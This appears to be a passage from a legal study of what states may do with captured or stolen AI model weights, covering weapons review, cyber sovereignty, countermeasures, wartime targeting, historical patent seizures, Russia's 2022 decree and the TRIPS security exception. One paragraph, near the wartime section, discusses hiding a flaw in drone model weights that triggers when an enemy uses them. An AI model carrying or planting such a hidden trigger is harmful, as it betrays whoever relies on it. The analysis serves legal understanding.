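The captor may have to review the model even without retraining it. Alcala explains that a weapon is new if it is new to the state that acquires it, so a captor should review captured weapons before formally issuing them to its forces, and cannot rely on the previous owner's review. Soldiers who pick up an enemy weapon and use it in the same battle are exempt. A unit could therefore fly a captured drone during that battle, but an army should review the drone's weights before installing them on a hundred other drones.

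Retraining could then require a second review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that an existing weapon becomes new when someone makes a material change to it. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. On this test, training a captured model to recognise the same vehicles in snow may be a minor change, while turning a model that summarised reports into one that proposes targets is clearly material. Some states and scholars want reviews throughout a system's life, which Buchan considers unnecessary.

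Article 36 covers only some military uses of a model. Buchan includes systems that help people choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision, but excludes those that only map terrain or help with navigation. The institute could probably use a captured model to translate routine documents without review.

A captor would find it difficult to conduct a proper review. Buchan says reviewers must understand how the system was trained and what the tests showed, and he warns that even developers cannot always explain a model's behaviour. A captor with only the weights has neither the training data nor the test results, so it would have to run all the tests itself.

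Compliance with Article 36 is also poor. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, and they tend to do so in secret. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. In the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Emily Bobenrieth notes that this policy covers modifications to autonomous weapons. A state that skips a required review breaches the Protocol, but the breach does not entitle the original owner to recover the weights.

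### Stealing weights in peacetime

Booty and pillage, in the legal sense, exist only in armed conflict, although Greulich and Jensen quote American military scholars who say that China has "pillaged" American companies. The traditional view is that international law does not forbid espionage as such. A spy who steals weights can go to prison under the victim state's law, but whether the spy's government has broken international law depends mainly on what sovereignty means in cyberspace.

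Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides governments into three camps by what they count as a violation of sovereignty in cyberspace. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, count any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory. Austria has extended this view to industrial espionage. Japan and most Western states require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with essential government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace and relies on the ban on intervention, which covers only coercive acts. Kurosaki also puts the United States in this camp because it has avoided taking a clear position.

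Copying another state's model weights violates its sovereignty only on the view held by France and the African Union. The copying causes no damage or loss of functionality, because the developer's model still works. It is also not a prohibited intervention, because it does not force the victim's government to change any policy.

Kurosaki sees a paradox for Britain and the United States, which have resisted a strict rule because it would make many of their own intelligence operations unlawful. Both now treat AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, but their legal positions give them no clear basis for saying that a state wronged them by stealing weights. Kurosaki cites the American export control on weights as official evidence that losing them harms national security. He expects AI to give more states a reason to support the strict rule, and thinks customary law, which develops from what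 states do and what they believe the law requires, already appears to be moving towards it.

The paradox is real, but the prediction is less certain. States that condemn all unauthorised access may still spy on others. Kurosaki answers that violations do not erase a rule if the violators deny them instead of claiming a right to commit them. But victims do not always call espionage unlawful. A former head of the CIA and NSA called the theft of the US government's personnel records "honorable espionage work". The export control on weights is weak evidence of harm, because the Commerce Department never enforced it and has now repealed it. Kurosaki also overstates the loss when he says that a state whose weights are stolen loses the capability itself. The state can still use its original copy.

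A 2015 promise between the United States and China comes closer to covering this kind of theft. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give its companies a competitive advantage. G20 leaders endorsed a similar rule in November. These are political commitments, not treaties, and in 2018 the United States accused China of breaking its promise.

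The pledges also leave out spying for military purposes, so the institute would not break them if it stole the weights only for its own military work. Renting the model to customers through a cloud company is closer to what the leaders had in mind, but the victim would have to show that the thieves intended to give companies a commercial advantage.

### What the victim state may do to the copy in peacetime

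A state can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. Lawyers call this retorsion. Breaking into the institute's network to delete the weights may need a stronger justification. International law excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is a countermeasure, which means a response to another state's breach that aims to make that state comply with the law. Greulich and Jensen add that it must be proportionate and reversible, and must not amount to a use of force. Because a countermeasure requires an earlier breach, the result depends on the view of sovereignty:

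| View of sovereignty | Copying the weights | Deleting the institute's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (France, African Union) | Breach | Breach, unless it qualifies as a countermeasure |
| Only certain harmful effects are a breach (Japan, most Western states) | Probably no breach | Probably a breach, with no countermeasure to excuse it |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (Britain) | No breach without coercion | No breach without coercion |

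The view that most Western states hold is the worst for the victim. Under this view, the victim probably breaks a rule by deleting the stolen copy, because that stops the institute's system from working, even though the thief broke no rule by copying the file.

On the French view, the victim could argue that deletion is proportionate because the institute loses only what it should not have had. Encrypting the copy and keeping the key would be easier to reverse than deletion. Before acting, the victim must normally ask the other state to comply, which would give the institute time to make backups. However, the rules allow urgent countermeasures without that warning.

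Action against the cloud company's copy is harder to justify. A countermeasure may target only the state responsible for the breach, and the third country may have done nothing wrong. The safer course is to ask its government to have the copy deleted. A plea of necessity can excuse action against an innocent state, but only if that action is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Stopping a model that is about to shut down a power grid might meet that test, but stopping a company from renting the model out cheaply would not.

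The victim may not bomb the institute in response to the theft alone, because self-defence requires an armed attack. Greulich and Jensen say that states have not accepted even massive thefts of intellectual property as armed attacks.

### What changes in wartime

If the two states are at war, the victim may attack the institute's server when the model makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying the server offers a definite military advantage. This applies whether the institute stole the weights or lawfully captured them. The attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

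The enemy's military may run the model in a data centre that serves civilians. *Military objectives*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes Germany's position that computer networks and even "data stocks" can become military targets if they have both civilian and military uses. If a hospital depends on the same data centre, wiping only the weights would normally do far less harm than a missile, so the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to delete them instead when feasible.

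A cloud company in a neutral country has more protection, because states at war may not fight on neutral territory. The neutral country must not let either side use its territory for military operations. If it cannot or will not stop one side from doing so, some states and scholars believe the other side may act there.

Under another 1907 treaty, the neutral government does not have to stop warring states from using its telegraph and telephone lines. It might argue that renting out computing is similar. The comparison is weak, because a telephone line only carries messages, while the data centre runs the enemy's model.

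An army can also prepare for capture by hiding a flaw in its drones' model weights that appears when the enemy uses them. The law of war permits ruses such as decoys and misinformation, so this is probably lawful, as long as the flaw does not cause the model to attack civilians.

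## When a state legalises the use of enemy technology: seized German patents and Russia's 2022 decree

A state can take an enemy's technology by passing a law, as well as by military capture. Its own courts will then treat the use as lawful, though courts in other countries need not. The United States seized German patents this way during the First World War. In 2022 Russia set compensation at zero for state-authorised use of patents whose owners came from "unfriendly" countries.

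### The sale to the Chemical Foundation

Before the war, Americans imported most of their dyes and many of their medicines from Germany, or made them under patents that Germans owned. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let the president license American firms to use those patents. It also created an Alien Property Custodian to look after enemy property. At first the Custodian could sell this property only to prevent waste, but in March 1918 Congress gave the Custodian the powers of an absolute owner. Congress authorised the seizure of the patents themselves a week before the armistice that November.

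The Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, worked out a plan with the chemical industry. In February 1919 a new company, the Chemical Foundation, was ready to buy the patents and license them to American firms on equal terms. Palmer's successor, Francis Garvan, sold the patents to the Foundation while he was also its president.

The Foundation paid $271,850 in total. The Third Circuit put the number of patents at about 4,500 in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), which is roughly $60 per patent. Moser and Voena (2009), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count 4,764 patents held by the Foundation in 1921, along with 874 trademarks and 492 copyrights.

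A later administration sued to undo the sale, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents for almost nothing. In 1926 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale, although the price was below the patents' commercial value. The Court found "no constitutional prohibition against confiscation of enemy properties", so Congress did not have to compensate the owners, and the peace treaty with Germany also barred their claims. A later bill, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Return of Alien Property*, nevertheless recognised German claims to reasonable compensation for certain patents that the United States had taken or used. Congress passed a version of it in 1928.

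The seizure covered only American patents, because each country grants its own. A German firm that lost its American patent on a dye could still hold a Swiss one. An American factory with a licence from the Foundation could make the dye and sell it in the United States, but the German firm could sue if the factory sold it in Switzerland.

### What the patents left out

To test whether the licences helped American chemists, Moser and Voena compared 335 narrow fields of chemistry in which an American firm had licensed at least one enemy patent with about 8,000 in which none had. After the war, American inventors obtained about 20% more patents in the licensed fields than expected from the comparison. The largest increase in applications began around 1929, eight or nine years after most of the licences.

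One reason for the delay is that the patents left out practical knowledge. The German company BASF described the temperatures and pressures of its process for making ammonia from the air, but not the catalysts, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate it. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

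A state that takes model weights gets a working product much faster than the American dye makers did, but the weights don't show how to train the next model.

### German know-how after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies tried to collect the knowledge that patents leave out. British and American teams toured German factories, questioned engineers and copied documents. Britain published its teams' reports, and anyone could buy them.

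The occupying powers seized German technology on their own authority. No peace treaty authorised the seizures, because Germany had surrendered unconditionally and no longer had a government. In September 1945 the powers ordered German authorities to hand over all war-related research and development, whether it belonged to the state or to private firms. Officials justified other removals as reparations, or classed equipment as war booty when it had a military use.

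The Allies generally did not pay the owners. When companies such as IG Farben and Siemens asked for money, British staff had instructions to refuse at once. The historian John Gimbel later put the value of what the Allies took at around $10 billion, though nobody could calculate it reliably.

British officials accepted that, once the patent system was working again, a German company could be liable for using a rival's patented process that it had read about in a report. They offered no such protection for unpatented processes, because a process in a published report was no longer secret.

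The publication of secrets in London is a closer precedent for weights than the Chemical Foundation, because it ended their secrecy everywhere, while seizing an American patent left the owner's patents in other countries intact. If a hostile state gave stolen weights to all its companies and one of them leaked the file, the developer could lose its trade secret even in countries that did not recognise the seizure.

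Reports turned out to be a poor way to transfer technology. According to *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* (O'Reagan, 2014), Britain shifted its effort towards know-how and skilled people. On 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers began waking about 2,300 German specialists before dawn and putting them and their families on trains east. A state that holds stolen weights might likewise want the developer's engineers, to train the next model.

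### Russia's zero rate

Under Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code, the government can let someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent for defence and security or, since 2021, to protect people's lives and health. The government must notify the owner and pay compensation, which it set in October 2021 at 0.5% of the user's revenue from the invention. On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Decree No. 299 cut the rate to zero for owners from "unfriendly" states, including the United States, Britain and every EU member.

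The decree removed the payment that certain foreign patent owners were due when the government authorised the use of their inventions. *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022), from Russia's patent institute FIPS, explains that the government must still authorise each use, and that a company that copies an invention without permission still infringes the patent. A note on JD Supra therefore goes too far when it describes the change as making Russian patents effectively worthless for many foreign owners.

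The known uses of Article 1360 concern medicines. Morgan Lewis' *Russian decree undermines value of certain patents* (2022) reports two by April 2022, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gurgula's *Invoking Article 73 TRIPS in good faith* (2023) identifies both as licences for the antiviral drug remdesivir. The government granted the second on 5 March 2022, the day before the decree, without mentioning compensation. Around the end of 2023 it also let Russian companies make semaglutide, which the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic. Denmark is on the unfriendly list, so the zero rate should apply.

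Some Russian judges went further than the decree. In March 2022 a court in Kirov rejected a trademark claim over the cartoon character Peppa Pig because of British sanctions, though an appeals court reversed the decision in June.

The decree would not legalise the use of stolen weights, because it covers only inventions, utility models and industrial designs. Law No. 46-FZ of 8 March 2022 comes closer. It lets the government list goods for which it suspends the protection of "results of intellectual activity", which in Russian law include trade secrets. So far, Gurgula explains, Russia has used this power mainly to allow imports of genuine goods, such as phones and games consoles, without the brand owner's consent. But a government could use similar wording to suspend a foreign developer's rights in its model.

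Anyone can read a patent, so a state only has to lift the ban on using the invention, but such a law could not supply a model's weights, which someone must first obtain. A thief could take them, or, if the developer runs its model in a data centre inside the hostile state, the state could order the data centre to hand over its copy. No one would then have broken in, and the developer would have a much weaker case that anyone had stolen the weights.

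### The security exception in TRIPS

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) limits how members can treat foreign owners. Gurgula argues that the zero rate breaks three of its rules, because Russia treats foreign owners worse than its own citizens, treats some foreigners worse than others, and fails to pay the "adequate remuneration" that Article 31 requires when a state overrides a patent. Article 31 has no counterpart for trade secrets. A law authorising the use of stolen weights, whether or not it required payment, would therefore have even less support in the agreement than a compulsory patent licence.

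Russia's best defence is Article 73, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The phrase "it considers" suggests that the state judges for itself. The United States called the exception self-judging in USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019).

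A panel in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia disagreed. After Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ copied the sports channels of the Qatari company beIN and retransmitted them within seconds. Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, and other Saudi measures stopped beIN from hiring local lawyers.

In its 2020 report, the panel first confirmed that there was an emergency. It then asked whether Saudi Arabia had identified its security interests well enough, and whether each measure was plausibly connected to them. Preventing beIN from using Saudi lawyers passed this lenient test because it fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ did not pass, because a prosecution required no contact with Qataris and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.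 The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records that Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022, before members had adopted the panel's report, so the report is persuasive but has no formal force.

On this test, Russia could plausibly defend unpaid use of a patent its army needs. Gurgula objects that a state that caused the emergency by starting a war cannot invoke the exception in good faith. *War, armed conflict, and the security exception in the TRIPS Agreement* (2024) argues instead that WTO panels have no authority to decide who is to blame for a war. Article 73 does not mention blame, and in 2019 a panel let Russia rely on an identical clause over its earlier conflict with Ukraine. Gurgula calls that decision a dangerous precedent, but for now it favours Russia.

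In the running example, a law that let the military institute use the stolen model for defence would probably pass the same test during a war or similar emergency. Renting the model to foreign customers looks more like beoutQ's business. The state might answer that the income pays for its army, but it could justify nearly any profitable piracy that way.

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the developer would have to persuade its own government to bring one. The United States would then have to explain why another state's security claim is open to review when it says its own claims are not. Even a win might achieve little, because a losing state can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

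### Selling access across a border

Suppose the institute's state passes a law authorising the institute to run the copy and sell access to it. Courts there will dismiss any claim by the developer. They would probably have done so without the law, but it also reassures local companies that want to use the model.

The institute could argue that foreign courts should respect an official act that took effect in the institute's own country. American courts sometimes do this. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to question Cuba's seizure of sugar on Cuban territory. But a seizure does not normally affect rights in other countries. After Cuba confiscated a drinks company, a federal appeals court held in *Maltina v. Cawy Bottling* (1972) that the former owners kept its American trademark. The developer's rights under American law should likewise survive, and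 a law passed after the theft does not undo a crime committed on American servers.

The law of the institute's home country does not protect the cloud company, because the company keeps its copy in a third country, where that country's trade secret law applies. The institute could avoid this problem by running the service from its home country. Only foreign customers' questions and the model's answers would then cross the border.

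This arrangement is much harder to stop than trade in physical goods. The US International Trade Commission can ban imports that involve unfair competition. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court let it exclude railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with a stolen process, although both the theft and the manufacture took place in China. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), which concerned digital models of teeth sent to Texas from Pakistan, the same court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles. The commission might therefore exclude a drone that carries the stolen weights, but not the answers from a server abroad.

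European law has a similar gap. A 2016 directive bans the import of goods that significantly benefit from a stolen trade secret, if the importer knew or should have known of the theft. A model's answer on a screen is hard to classify as goods, but the directive also covers goods whose design or production benefits from the secret. If a customer used the stolen model to design a pump and shipped it to Germany, the developer could argue that the pump was an infringing product. A court might hesitate to extend the ban that far, especially if the model had contributed only a small part of the design.

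The developer can still sue the institute over sales in the customer's country if state immunity does not block the claim, and sanctions may stop American customers from paying. The institute's state could try to protect it by ordering the developer not to sue abroad, but that would probably break TRIPS. In 2025, WTO arbitrators considered Chinese court orders that restrained patent owners from suing elsewhere, and found that a member must not frustrate other members' systems for protecting intellectual property in their own territories, according to the National Law Review. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) objects that this duty goes beyond the agreement's text. Even if the arbitrators are right, a state that only authorises use at home probably does not breach the duty. The developer's case would be stronger if the law also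 authorised sales to customers in countries where the developer's rights still apply.
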